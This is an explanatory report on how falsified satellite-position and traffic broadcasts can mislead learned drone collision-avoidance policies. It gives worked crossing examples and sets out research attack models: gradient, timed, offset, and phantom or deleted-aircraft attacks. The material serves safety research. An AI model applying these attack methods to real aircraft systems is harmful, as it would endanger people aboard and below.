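# How falsified position and traffic data affect learned aircraft collision avoidance

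## What does a learned avoidance policy rely on, and what counts as a falsified input?

Airliners carry TCAS, a system that uses hand-written rules to advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also tried training neural networks on simulated encounters to choose manoeuvres. The trained network, called a learned avoidance policy, takes a description of nearby traffic and outputs a command, such as a change of speed or heading. Most of the interest is in using these policies for delivery drones and air taxis, because their operators hope to fly more aircraft at once than human controllers could keep apart.

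A learned avoidance policy relies only on its input data. Most of that data comes from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS). Each aircraft uses it to calculate its own position, then sends that position to nearby aircraft by radio. Spoofing means supplying a receiver with false signals or messages that it accepts as real. A spoofed aircraft may make a manoeuvre that is sensible given its data, but the traffic it is avoiding is somewhere else or does not exist.

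### Where learned policies fit, and whether anyone uses them

The United Nations agency for civil aviation, ICAO, divides the work of keeping aircraft apart into strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Strategic conflict management happens mostly before take-off, when planners arrange routes and departure times so that flights do not need the same airspace at the same time. During flight, separation provision keeps aircraft at least a required minimum distance apart, with a controller, a pilot or a machine adjusting speed, heading or height. Collision avoidance is the last resort when separation provision has failed.

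For small drones, the middle layer of collision avoidance is the weak one. Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA memorandum, point out that drone traffic management mainly plans ahead, in airspace that the drones largely have to themselves, while detect-and-avoid equipment reacts to other aircraft at close range. Many learned policies are designed to fill the gap between the two. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, favour learning for this layer because plans made before flight work badly when something unexpected happens, such as a sudden airspace closure. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated package deliveries over Dallas and found that two fleets with different learned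 policies could settle into a stable pattern that kept them safely apart.

Researchers have also considered learned methods for the other layers. In *AAM-Gym*, Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues (2022) describe a simulation test bed from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for algorithms that plan flights, separate traffic or avoid collisions. In *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Roux, Perotto and Picard of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA argue for learned last-moment avoidance when several aircraft converge.

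All of this work is still in simulation. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a policy trained this way is separating aircraft in routine service, and the rules it would need are unfinished. Wing and colleagues found in 2025 that US regulations gave operators no basis for relying on automation as the means of separation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, with a legal deadline of 7 December 2026. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the final text was still under federal review four days before the deadline.

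Europe is at a similar stage. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the first AI rules proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cover networks that learn from fixed sets of examples and leave reinforcement learning, the method used to train most avoidance policies, for a later extension. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Draft guidance that EASA released in June does cover reinforcement learning, along with "advanced automation", which EASA defines as automated operation with limited or no real-time human intervention. That definition would seem to include a drone that changes speed with nobody monitoring it.

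The delay also has technical causes. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes learned policies as opaque and hard to verify, and says that researchers often have to simplify the simulated airspace to get training to work. AI is further along in planning. Since 21 September 2026, the FAA has used its SMART platform at three Washington-area airports to predict and reduce flight disruptions, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (2026). Some drones also carry software that automatically steers them away from other aircraft, but this software may follow fixed rules instead of a learned policy.

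### How a policy learns to keep its distance

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulator, receives points or penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for small delivery drones. It is a good example because it is simple and its designers built it with false position data in mind. The simulated drones fly routes of about 10 km that cross once and later merge, and the policy controls only their speed.

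The *state* is each drone's true position, heading and speed. The *observation* is the information about the state that the policy receives, which can be wrong. The *action* is the policy's choice. Here, the policy chooses once a second from three options: slow down by 2.57 m/s (5 knots), hold speed, or speed up by the same amount.

After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, which here is a penalty for being close to other drones. A neighbour more than 500 m away adds no penalty. Within 500 m the penalty rises linearly as the distance shrinks, reaching 0.08 points at 100 m, and a neighbour at 100 m or less adds one further point. The simulator sums these penalties over all neighbours and adds a small penalty for changing speed, to discourage needless changes. Zongo and colleagues compute the reward from the true state even when the policy receives a false observation, because collisions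 depend on where the aircraft actually are.

A policy that cared only about the current second would brake too late. (At 20 m/s, the cruise speed of these drones, a lot happens in ten seconds.) Training therefore relies on a *value function*, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given state:

V(S) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. Zongo and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a penalty a minute later counts for a little over half as much. A low value for the discounted sum means trouble ahead, even if no other drone is close yet. The network that chooses the speed also estimates this value, and it was trained for two million steps.

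The distances in the reward correspond to two failures that researchers count. A *loss of separation* occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance. A *near mid-air collision*, or NMAC, occurs when they come within a much smaller distance, and it serves as a proxy for an actual collision. Both thresholds vary between studies. Zongo and colleagues set the NMAC threshold at 100 m and count distances from 100 m to 500 m as loss of separation. Roux and colleagues use 500 feet, about 150 m, for an NMAC. Brittain and colleagues also use 150 m, and they set a limit of 450 m for loss of "well clear", the aviation term for a comfortable margin. They note that air taxis had no agreed standard for that margin. An encounter at 120 m is therefore an NMAC in two of these studies but a loss of separation in the third, so raw counts are risky to compare.

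### One decision, from satellite fix to speed change

If two of the delivery drones fly at 20 m/s on routes that cross at a right angle, and both will reach the crossing at the same time, the gap between them closes at about 28 m/s. The policy has about 14 seconds, and so about 14 decisions, as the gap shrinks from 500 m to 100 m.

Each decision starts with data from navigation receivers. The *ownship*, the drone whose policy is deciding, calculates its position and speed from satellite signals. The *intruder*, the drone it must avoid, does the same and broadcasts its identity and position in a Remote ID message. The ownship receives this message and those of any other drones nearby.

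The next step turns these reports into a table of numbers, with one row for the ownship and one for each of up to five intruders. Each row has six entries: two position coordinates, the heading, the speed, the distance left to the destination and the previous speed command. This table, which holds 36 numbers when full, is the observation (many papers call it an observation vector), and the network receives no other information about the traffic.

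The network encodes the ownship's row separately from the intruders' rows. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each intruder, then merges the intruder rows into a single summary. The network uses this summary and the ownship's row to compute a probability for each of the three speed commands. The policy samples one command according to these probabilities, the drone's flight controller carries it out, and the cycle repeats a second later.

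No step in this chain compares a reported position with an independent measurement. Ground radar can verify what airliners broadcast, as Zongo and colleagues observe, but small drones depend on one another's reports. A real drone that worked this way would rely on a neighbour's report even to determine that the neighbour was within 500 m.

Drones can detect crewed aircraft through a different broadcast, Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), which is described in *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. An aircraft with "ADS-B Out" transmits its GPS location, altitude and velocity to any receiver in range at least once a second, whereas radar updates a position every 5 to 12 seconds. The message carries no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify the sender from the message alone. US rules generally keep drones from transmitting on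 ADS-B, partly because their numbers could saturate the frequencies, but drones may receive these broadcasts ("ADS-B In"). By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond line of sight, and according to GAO most of them relied on ADS-B In to detect other aircraft.

Other learned policies use different inputs. The policy Panda and Guo trained takes the position and velocity of the nearest moving obstacle, relative to the drone, from ADS-B. Roux and colleagues give each aircraft the distance, bearing, heading and speed of its neighbours, but not its own coordinates. Such a policy still depends on GNSS when an intruder's position comes from a broadcast, because the aircraft has to subtract its own position to get the distance, and an error in either position carries into the result.

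### Falsified, as opposed to noisy, missing or mistaken

An input is falsified when someone deliberately supplies or alters it so that the policy acts on a false value. Researchers call this an observation attack because it changes only the policy's observation and leaves the aircraft's actual positions unchanged at that instant.

Falsified input differs from both ordinary sensor noise and loss of signal. Roux and colleagues model noise by adding a small random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every observed quantity. These errors change direction from one second to the next and are unrelated to the traffic. A jammed receiver delivers no position at all, which is at least noticeable in principle, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps delivering positions that look normal.

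Honest error is the hardest to distinguish from falsified input. Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings, and the reflections can put a drone's measured position 10 to 60 m from its true one, according to measurements that Zongo and colleagues cite. The error can also stay in the same direction for a while. But nobody chose it, and it is no more likely to bring two drones together than to move them apart.

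Size alone therefore does not distinguish an attack from ordinary GPS errors among skyscrapers. Zongo and colleagues base the limits of their simulated attack on honest errors. The adversary may shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m, the speed by up to 2 m/s and the heading by up to 5 degrees. These shifts count as an attack because the adversary chooses the direction of each one to do the most harm. This is a reasonable way to study degraded and spoofed GPS together, but it can understate spoofing, since a real spoofer is not limited to 60 m.

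### Four ways to falsify the traffic picture

A **false ownship position** occurs when the drone's own receiver accepts false satellite signals, so the policy works from the wrong location. This distorts the geometry of every encounter the drone is in. For example, if the reported position is 60 m east of the real one, every correctly reported intruder appears 60 m further west, relative to the drone, than it is.

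The false position also reaches neighbouring drones, because the drone builds its broadcast from the same receiver. A digital signature would not correct the position, since the transmitter is working properly and the message does come from the aircraft it names. If the interference covers an area, several drones send one another false positions, and every row of the observation can be false at once. Zongo and colleagues designed their model around this situation, which earlier work on single aircraft had left out.

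**False data about a real intruder.** The ownship's position data is correct, but the reported position, heading or speed of a neighbour is wrong. The cause may be the neighbour's own spoofed receiver, as above, or a message that someone else sent in its name. The ownship's policy receives the same input in either case. This affects less of the input than a false ownship position does, because only the geometry between the ownship and that neighbour is wrong.

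A **phantom aircraft** appears in the data but does not exist. It adds a row to the policy's observation and can cause a needless manoeuvre, which in dense traffic may bring the drone closer to a real aircraft. If the policy has a fixed number of intruder slots, such as five, a phantom that takes one could also push a real aircraft off the list.

**A real aircraft can be missing from the data.** The observation then lacks that aircraft's row, so nothing in the input prompts the policy to avoid it. Some designs make the omission invisible. For algorithms that need an input of constant length, the test bed of Brittain and colleagues fills unused intruder slots with zeros, so the input is the same whether an aircraft is hidden or absent.

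Position data can also be missing for innocent reasons. GAO notes that gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without ADS-B, and that some military and law-enforcement flights may switch it off. A policy therefore cannot treat every gap in the data as suspicious. The proposed US drone rule would make missing broadcasts matter more. Small drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Ryan explains that under the proposal, crewed aircraft that broadcast no position would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone. Crewed aircraft that do broadcast would keep their priority, but the drone can honour it only if it receives the broadcast.

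The experiments do not cover these cases evenly. Zongo and colleagues alter the reported values of aircraft that are really there, including ownship positions and data about real intruders. Their adversary cannot add or delete rows in the table, so their results do not directly measure the effect of phantom or missing aircraft.

Cameras, acoustic sensors and ground radar can detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and general aviation groups told GAO that the safest arrangement today would be ADS-B plus one of these. An attacker could in principle falsify these sensors too, for example with an image pattern that hides an aircraft from a camera's detection software, or with a false radar or lidar return (lidar measures distance with laser light). Research on fooling cameras and lidar has concentrated on road vehicles, and there appears to be little on aircraft avoidance. The learned policies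 described above receive the position and motion of traffic as already computed numbers, so their simulations cannot test errors that arise inside a camera or radar.

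## How does a false position lead to lost separation?

A false position can make a real conflict look harmless. It can also prompt a manoeuvre towards real traffic, or cause a wrong manoeuvre whose effects spread to neighbouring aircraft. In each case, the position error distorts a prediction of how close two aircraft will come.

### Predicting the closest approach

Suppose two aircraft fly at the same height, each holding its speed and heading. Only their motion relative to each other matters. The relative position **p** is the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and the relative velocity **v** is the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. After t seconds the distance between them is |**p** + **v**t|. The square of that distance is

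|**p**|² + 2t(**p** · **v**) + t²|**v**|²

where **p** · **v** means pₓvₓ + p_y v_y. Plotted against t, this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the time to closest approach:

t* = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The distance at that moment is the miss distance:

d* = |**p** + **v**t*| = |pₓv_y − p_y vₓ| / |**v**|

Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, warn against relying on the miss distance alone. If t* is negative, the closest approach is in the past and a small miss distance is no cause for alarm. They also remove the outer bars in the numerator of d* to give a signed version, whose sign shows on which side the intruder will pass.

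A learned policy isn't explicitly programmed with these formulas, but its training penalties depend on the actual distances between aircraft. To score well, it has to respond to much the same quantities.

### A real conflict that looks harmless

Two delivery drones fly at 20 m/s on routes that cross at a right angle. The ownship is 280 m west of the crossing, flying east, and the intruder is 360 m south of it, flying north. Relative to the ownship, the intruder's position is **p** = (280, −360) m and its velocity is **v** = (−20, 20) m/s. Then **p** · **v** = −12,800 and |**v**|² = 800, so the drones are closest after 16 seconds. The miss distance is |5,600 − 7,200| / 28.3, or about 57 m, which is within the 100 m radius that Zongo and colleagues use to define an NMAC.

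The conflict is easy to fix early. The ownship will reach the crossing first, so it should speed up to get further ahead. One increase of 2.57 m/s, the step in Zongo and colleagues' simulation, raises the miss distance to 84 m. A second increase one second later raises it to 106 m, provided the first comes within about 1.8 seconds. A drone that did nothing for seven seconds would need five increases in a row to clear 100 m.

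Now suppose the ownship's reported position is 60 m too far forward and the intruder's is 60 m too far back. The aircraft appear to be 220 m and 420 m from the crossing, with a miss distance of 141 m. They are still headed for an NMAC, but the reported positions no longer show it. If the offsets persist, the reported positions won't show it at any point up to the crossing.

The table compares this error with two others of the same size.

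| Reported positions | Ownship to crossing | Intruder to crossing | Time to closest approach | Apparent miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 280 m | 360 m | 16 s | 57 m, ownship crosses first |
| Ownship 60 m forward, intruder 60 m back | 220 m | 420 m | 16 s | 141 m, ownship crosses first |
| Both 60 m forward | 220 m | 300 m | 13 s | 57 m, ownship crosses first |
| Ownship 60 m back, intruder 60 m forward | 340 m | 300 m | 16 s | 28 m, intruder crosses first |

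The effect of a position error depends on its direction as well as its size. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) shows that only the part of the error at right angles to the relative velocity changes the miss distance, while the rest changes the timing. Moving both drones' reported positions forward makes the conflict look three seconds closer but no less severe.

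A policy might not entirely ignore an apparent miss of 141 m, because Zongo and colleagues' reward still penalises that distance. But the penalty is about 0.07 points a second, compared with 1.09 at 57 m, so the false data remove most of the incentive to act.

False velocities can also hide a conflict, but their effect shrinks as the closest approach nears, while the effect of a constant position error does not. If the ownship's reported speed is 2 m/s too high, the apparent miss distance at the start is 78 m instead of 57 m. Five seconds before the closest approach, it is 63 m, because the velocity error has less time left to add up.

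A constant error also defeats the usual remedy for noise, which is to check repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues calculated the chance that a conventional detector would fail at every check to detect a borderline conflict, in which aircraft were expected to pass 45 m apart when 50 m was required. With reported positions accurate to 30 m, the chance was 0.3% when the detector looked five seconds ahead and 0.03% when it looked seven seconds ahead. The calculation treats each check as an independent trial, but a spoofed receiver can produce the same error every time, in which case extra checks make a missed conflict almost no less likely.

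Even when no data is falsified, a calculation that uses only the best estimate of position can miss a conflict. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated crossing in which positions and velocities were known only within limits. The standard method, using the estimated positions, classified none of the plausible velocities as leading to a collision. When they sampled 10,000 combinations of position and velocity from within the same limits, 19% led to a collision.

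### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If the ownship's position is wrong by **e**ₒ and the intruder's by **e**ᵢ, the relative position becomes

**p** + (**e**ᵢ − **e**ₒ)

Only the difference between the two drones' position errors does harm. If both drones report themselves 60 m east of where they are, the calculated relative position, time to closest approach and miss distance are still correct. In the crossing example, the errors differ by 85 m, all of it perpendicular to the relative velocity, so the miss distance grows from 57 m to 141 m.

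According to *Location as a service with a MEC architecture* (2026), a study of road vehicles, nearby receivers share the ordinary satellite navigation errors that arise in the satellites and along the signal's path, so comparing their measurements removes those errors. Errors from reflections off buildings don't cancel this way because they depend on exactly where each receiver is, so two drones in the same city can have quite different errors.

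A spoofer that affects a whole area often gives each aircraft a different error rather than a shared one. Chen, Dong and Duan proved in *Impacts of a Single GPS Spoofer on Multiple Receivers* that receivers in different places calculate the same position when they all lock on to one false signal, and they found the same in experiments. Two drones that are really 456 m apart, as at the start of the crossing example, would then report the same point, because the difference between their errors cancels their entire separation. The data would show a collision already under way, with no indication of which way to move apart.

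Records of real flights show a similar pattern. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects spoofing by searching for clusters of different aircraft reporting roughly the same place at the same time. The paper reports six separate areas in Myanmar where, on one day in March 2025, spoofed aircraft appeared to be flying in circles between 60 m and 400 m across.

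Even when the drone's position and the positions of other traffic have the same error, some of the policy's inputs are wrong. A destination, waypoint or building has a fixed position on the map, so the drone's calculated distance to it can be wrong by up to the full error. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) describes a policy that takes as inputs the obstacle's position and the goal's position, each minus the drone's own. A shared error cancels in the first input but not in the second, so the drone could keep a safe distance from other traffic while heading for the wrong place.

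In Zongo and colleagues' design, the distance to the destination would be wrong in the same way, and so would every pair of coordinates. Their network receives those coordinates as separate numbers and has to learn from experience that only the differences matter for separation. The design does not guarantee that it learns this exactly, so a shared error that cancels in the geometry could still change the network's output.

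### A manoeuvre towards real traffic

In the last row of the table, the false data leads the ownship to a response that is less safe than doing nothing. The ownship is actually on course to cross first, but the reports show the intruder crossing first, with an apparent miss distance of 28 m. Slowing down to let the intruder pass is the sensible response to that data, but it reduces the ownship's real lead. After two speed reductions, one second apart, the apparent miss distance is 92 m and the true one is 8 m. After a third, the apparent distance is 126 m, comfortably clear of an NMAC, while the true distance is 44 m.

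Steering can fail in the same way. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) describes an avoidance rule that steers the drone in the opposite direction to the miss vector, which points from the drone to the intruder at their predicted closest approach. If false data put the intruder on the wrong side of the drone, the drone turns towards the real intruder.

Encounters with a very small miss distance are the most vulnerable to position errors, because a modest error is enough to change the side on which the other aircraft appears to pass. Rahman and colleagues found that when the expected miss distance is zero, random position errors make an avoidance command about equally likely to go either way, and the command may reverse from one second to the next. Reversals become rarer once a manoeuvre has opened up some distance. That correction depends on the errors averaging out, whereas a constant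 false offset would keep favouring the same wrong side.

A false conflict can also cause harm. Suppose the ownship is actually 280 m from the crossing and the intruder 480 m, so they will pass 141 m apart. If the ownship's reported position is 60 m too far back and the intruder's is 60 m too far forward, the apparent miss distance is 57 m, and the ownship speeds up to get clear. This does not harm the intruder, but suppose a third drone, correctly reported, is flying 130 m ahead of the ownship on the same route at 20 m/s. Two speed increases would bring the ownship within 100 m of the third drone in about six seconds. The ownship's false position also makes that drone appear 190 m away, so the manoeuvre looks safe.

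In a simulation reported in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), a drone flown by a learned policy reached its target accurately on correct data but reversed its path and collided when the experimenters falsified its inputs. They placed no limit on the size of the falsification, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not that a realistic error would cause it.

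### How one wrong move spreads

In a crossing, either aircraft can maintain separation by acting alone. In the original example, an intruder with correct data could raise the miss distance to about 120 m by slowing down twice, even if the ownship did nothing. This protection is lost when both drones' receivers are spoofed, because the intruder then calculates the same 141 m, which looks safe.

Using the same policy on every aircraft, as Zongo and colleagues do, adds to the problem. It helps in normal traffic, because the policy trains alongside copies of itself and can adapt to their behaviour. But neighbouring aircraft with the same false picture of the traffic are likely to make compatible mistakes, and none of them runs a differently designed system that might respond differently.

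A wrong move can also affect aircraft whose own data are correct. A drone that brakes for no reason forces the one behind it to brake, and the delay may make that second drone reach a crossing at the same time as a third. Rahman and colleagues warn of such a domino effect when aircraft in dense traffic each solve their own conflicts.

Drone swarms offer the most direct evidence, although their rules are hand-written rather than learned. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms in which spoofing gave one drone a position error of 5 m or 10 m. They excluded collisions involving that drone. In one example, the spoofed drone drifts away from a neighbour. The rule for keeping the swarm together then pulls the neighbour sideways, outweighs its obstacle avoidance and sends it into an obstacle.

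With one popular set of swarm rules, their search program found a way to make another drone collide in 21% of missions with five drones and a 5 m error, and in 74% with 15 drones and a 10 m error. The program was looking for the worst case, so these percentages are not the odds that a chance error of that size would cause a crash. For five drones and a 10 m error, it succeeded in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for a random search. The same chain of cause and effect applies to delivery drones, since they also react to one another's reports, but the percentages would not, because a separation policy for delivery drones has no rule for staying together.

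### Sudden changes of action

With velocities fixed, moving a reported position by 1 m changes the miss distance predicted from geometry by at most 1 m. A neural network has no such built-in limit on how much a small position error can change its output.

A network like Zongo and colleagues' scores each of its three speed commands and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "speed up" leads "hold" by three points, which under the usual conversion makes it about 20 times as likely. Reversing those odds takes a six-point swing, from a three-point lead to a three-point deficit. The observation contains 36 numbers, so a change worth a sixth of a point in each would be enough, provided all the changes pushed the same way. A gradient attack calculates such a combination of changes, which random noise rarely produces.

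A hand-written rule can also switch abruptly, for example when the predicted miss distance falls below 100 m, but its designers chose that threshold and can test on either side of it. A network's switching points result from training and may not match any important change in the geometry. An error in the distance to the destination could be enough to move the input across one of these points, even though that distance has no bearing on whether two drones will collide.

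These points are hard to locate because the value network that Zongo and colleagues use is piecewise affine, meaning its output follows a different straight-line formula in each region of the input space. The rate at which the output responds to an input can therefore change abruptly at the border between regions. They acknowledge that the smoothness assumption behind one of their mathematical guarantees fails at these borders. Good behaviour at one set of positions is thus weak evidence about behaviour at positions a few metres away.

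A single sudden change is seldom dangerous. If the ownship at the crossing slowed by one step for one second and then returned to 20 m/s, the true miss distance would shrink by less than 2 m. False data become dangerous when they keep the policy on the wrong side of a switching point for several decisions in a row.

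## How are attacks on these policies simulated?

Researchers simulate an attack by inserting an attack function between the simulator and the policy. The simulator moves the aircraft according to their true state s, while the attack function gives the policy a false observation s̃. Most studies alter only the numbers that reach the policy and do not simulate radio signals.

Attack functions differ in how much an attacker would have to know about the policy and in how closely the false numbers resemble something a navigation receiver could report.

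### Random noise as a baseline

The simplest function adds a random error to each number:

s̃ = s + n

This is ordinary sensor noise, redrawn at every time step, and producing it requires no knowledge of the policy. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) adds the noise one stage earlier, to the simulated distances between the drone and each satellite, and calculates the position from those distances. The position error then depends on where the satellites are in the sky, as it does in a real receiver.

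Random noise is a useful control because it isn't chosen to cause a particular error and doesn't depend on earlier noise. In Zongo and colleagues' design, a full traffic table holds 24 values, made up of position coordinates, speeds and headings. Suppose a shift in any one of them could move the policy's score for an action by one point, and that these effects add. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is √24, or about 5 points. An attacker who picks every sign can move the score by 24 points. Testing noise and attacks of the same size therefore shows how much of the harm comes from the attacker's choices rather than the size of the errors.

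### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack chooses those signs using the network's own derivatives, which give the rate at which an output changes as each input number changes. The one-step version, known as the fast gradient sign method, shifts every number by the same amount ε:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇J)

J is small when the policy strongly favours its top-rated action and grows as that preference weakens, so raising J pushes the policy away from that action. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, used this method on a policy with two networks, one that estimates progress towards the destination and one that estimates safety. They used derivatives from the safety network to try to cause collisions and derivatives from the progress network to try to cause delay.

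One large step can miss, because the derivatives at the true observation may no longer hold a short distance away. The iterated version takes N smaller steps and recalculates the derivatives after each. Panda and colleagues write it as

sₙ₊₁ = Proj[sₙ + (ε/N) · sign(∇L)]

where L is the policy's training loss, which rises as its chosen action gets worse. Proj returns the result to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. No number may end up more than ε from its true value, and the whole must remain a valid observation. Since N steps of ε/N can never add up to more than ε, only the second condition has any effect here, but versions with larger steps need both.

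To carry out a gradient attack, an attacker would need the complete neural network and the exact observation at that moment. The attacker would also need to control every number in the observation separately, which is hard to do by spoofing. Someone who falsifies a drone's satellite position picks one false position and velocity, and the reported distance to the destination follows from that choice. A gradient attack, however, can move the drone's coordinates closer to the destination while increasing the reported distance to it.

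### Attacks at selected moments

An attacker can limit how often the data are false as well as how false they are. Wang and colleagues cap the number of attacked time steps and choose them with a method called the strategically timed attack. It converts the policy's estimated value Q for each action into a probability, in proportion to e^Q, and then calculates the preference

p = (largest probability) − (smallest probability)

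The attack switches on when p exceeds a threshold β, so lowering β makes attacks more frequent. If the policy rates all actions equally, p is zero, and forcing it to take a different action would do little harm. Wang and colleagues' policy has nine actions. If it rates one of them a full point above the other eight, the probabilities are 25% for that action and 9% for each of the others, so p is the difference, 0.16. In their simulations, attacking about a quarter of the steps raised the collision rate as much as attacking all of them.

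The method assumes an attacker who can calculate the policy's value estimates in real time. It uses fewer false readings on the grounds that they are harder to detect, but the opposite may be true for position data. A reported position that jumps for one second and then jumps back is easier to notice than one that is always wrong by the same amount.

### Corruption at rate R

Zongo and colleagues combine a gradient attack with chance. At each time step the policy receives

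- the true state S, with probability 1 − R
- the false state S − κ · sign(∇V), with probability R

V is the value function, and the bounds κ are the 60 m, 2 m/s and 5 degrees given earlier. Separate bounds in physical units are more realistic than a single ε for every variable.

The formula comes from approximating V as linear near the true state. If gᵢ is the derivative of V with respect to the i-th number and δᵢ is the shift in that number, V changes by the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The attacker can minimise each product separately by shifting each number by the full permitted amount, κᵢ, in the direction that lowers V. The total drop is the sum of κᵢ|gᵢ|, and finding the shifts takes only one gradient calculation. The approximation is most accurate for small shifts, and 60 m is not small compared with the 100 m threshold for a near mid-air collision.

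This adversary lowers the network's estimated value, which makes the traffic look as dangerous as it can. It therefore tends to cause false alarms and wrong responses to them. It would generally not hide a conflict the way the earlier example did, where a true miss distance of 57 m looked like 141 m, because that would raise the estimated value. The attack is the worst case for the network's estimate, but not necessarily for the real distance between aircraft.

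The attacker must know the value network. During training, Zongo and colleagues compute the derivatives from a frozen copy of the nominal policy's value network, so the attack does not adapt as the new policy learns.

The model also draws each second's observation separately, so it leaves out persistence, which Zongo and colleagues list among its limits. At R = 0.35, the chance that any five consecutive observations are all false is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%, although a spoofed receiver can easily be wrong for five seconds in a row.

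### Constant and growing offsets

A constant offset b is persistent by design:

p̃ = p + b

Here p is the drone's true position and p̃ is the reported one. Panda and colleagues keep the offset constant for the whole flight, so the reported velocity remains correct. The attacker doesn't need to know the policy. The model omits the start of the attack, when the reported position would have to jump or drift away from the true one. The offset also doesn't respond to traffic, so whether it hides a conflict or exaggerates it depends on the encounter.

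Panda and Guo add a start by blending the true position with a false target position:

p̃ = (1 − α)p + α · p_target

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1, which avoids a jump in position but can still produce a jump in apparent speed. If the target were 1 km away and the blend took 50 seconds, the reported position would suddenly start moving at about 20 m/s. Once α reaches 1, the reported position is the target, however the drone moves. In the experiment, the target is the fixed origin of the map, so the reported position eventually stops moving.

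Panda and colleagues' second attack limits the offset in size, rate and acceleration:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + rₜΔt, with |bₜ| ≤ b_max, |rₜ| ≤ r_max and |rₜ − rₜ₋₁| ≤ a_max Δt

Here rₜ is the rate at which the offset changes. The offset points away from the nearest obstacle, so the drone appears to have more room than it does. It is zero while the obstacle is far away and phases in as the drone gets closer. The attacker must know the true positions of the drone and the obstacle but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

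The rate limit greatly restricts the offset in a short encounter. In the crossing example of the previous section, the drones were 16 seconds from their closest approach. An offset growing by 1 m/s from that point would reach only 16 m, far short of the 60 m in that example. The model also includes only one obstacle at a time. In dense traffic, an offset that makes one aircraft look farther away makes an aircraft on the opposite side look closer.

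### Phantom and deleted aircraft

If the observation is a list of intruders, a phantom adds an entry and a deletion removes one:

s̃ = s ∪ {phantom} or s̃ = s \ {intruder j}

Hiding a real aircraft or adding a phantom requires no knowledge of the network, but the attacker would have to know the traffic well enough to choose which aircraft to hide or where a phantom would matter. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes invented aircraft from replays and masquerades. In a replay, the data show an aircraft where it was earlier. In a masquerade, a real aircraft appears under another's identity, so its position may be right but everything inferred from its identity is wrong.

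Simulating a deletion requires choosing what to put in the empty slot. AAM-Gym, the test bed of Brittain and colleagues, uses zeros, which are ambiguous because intruder positions are relative to the ownship. Read literally, a row of zeros describes an intruder at the ownship's exact position, so the network has to learn that it means no intruder is present.

Experiments on lost messages come close to testing deletions. *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks* (Panda and Guo, 2023) studied drone avoidance under gradient attacks and dropped data packets. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei) included airliners that receive no information about other aircraft and hold their speed. That differs from a deletion, in which the policy keeps manoeuvring with incomplete information.

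### Attacks built without access to the network

Gradient attacks don't strictly require the real network. An attacker can train a stand-in to imitate the observed behaviour of the aircraft, and then use the stand-in's derivatives in the same formula:

s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇J_stand-in)

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* describes AdapAM, a framework that works this way. It also selects which agent to mislead and which harmful action to induce. The approach depends on how well the stand-in matches the original, and the attacker still has to control the numbers the target receives.

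Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do not use a stand-in. They consider attackers who can read the agents' observations but not their networks, and attackers with no access at all. Their method makes cooperating agents perceive their surroundings inconsistently, and they tested it in 22 simulated environments. The idea would also apply to a crossing, where two drones could each receive data showing that the other will arrive first, and both slow down.

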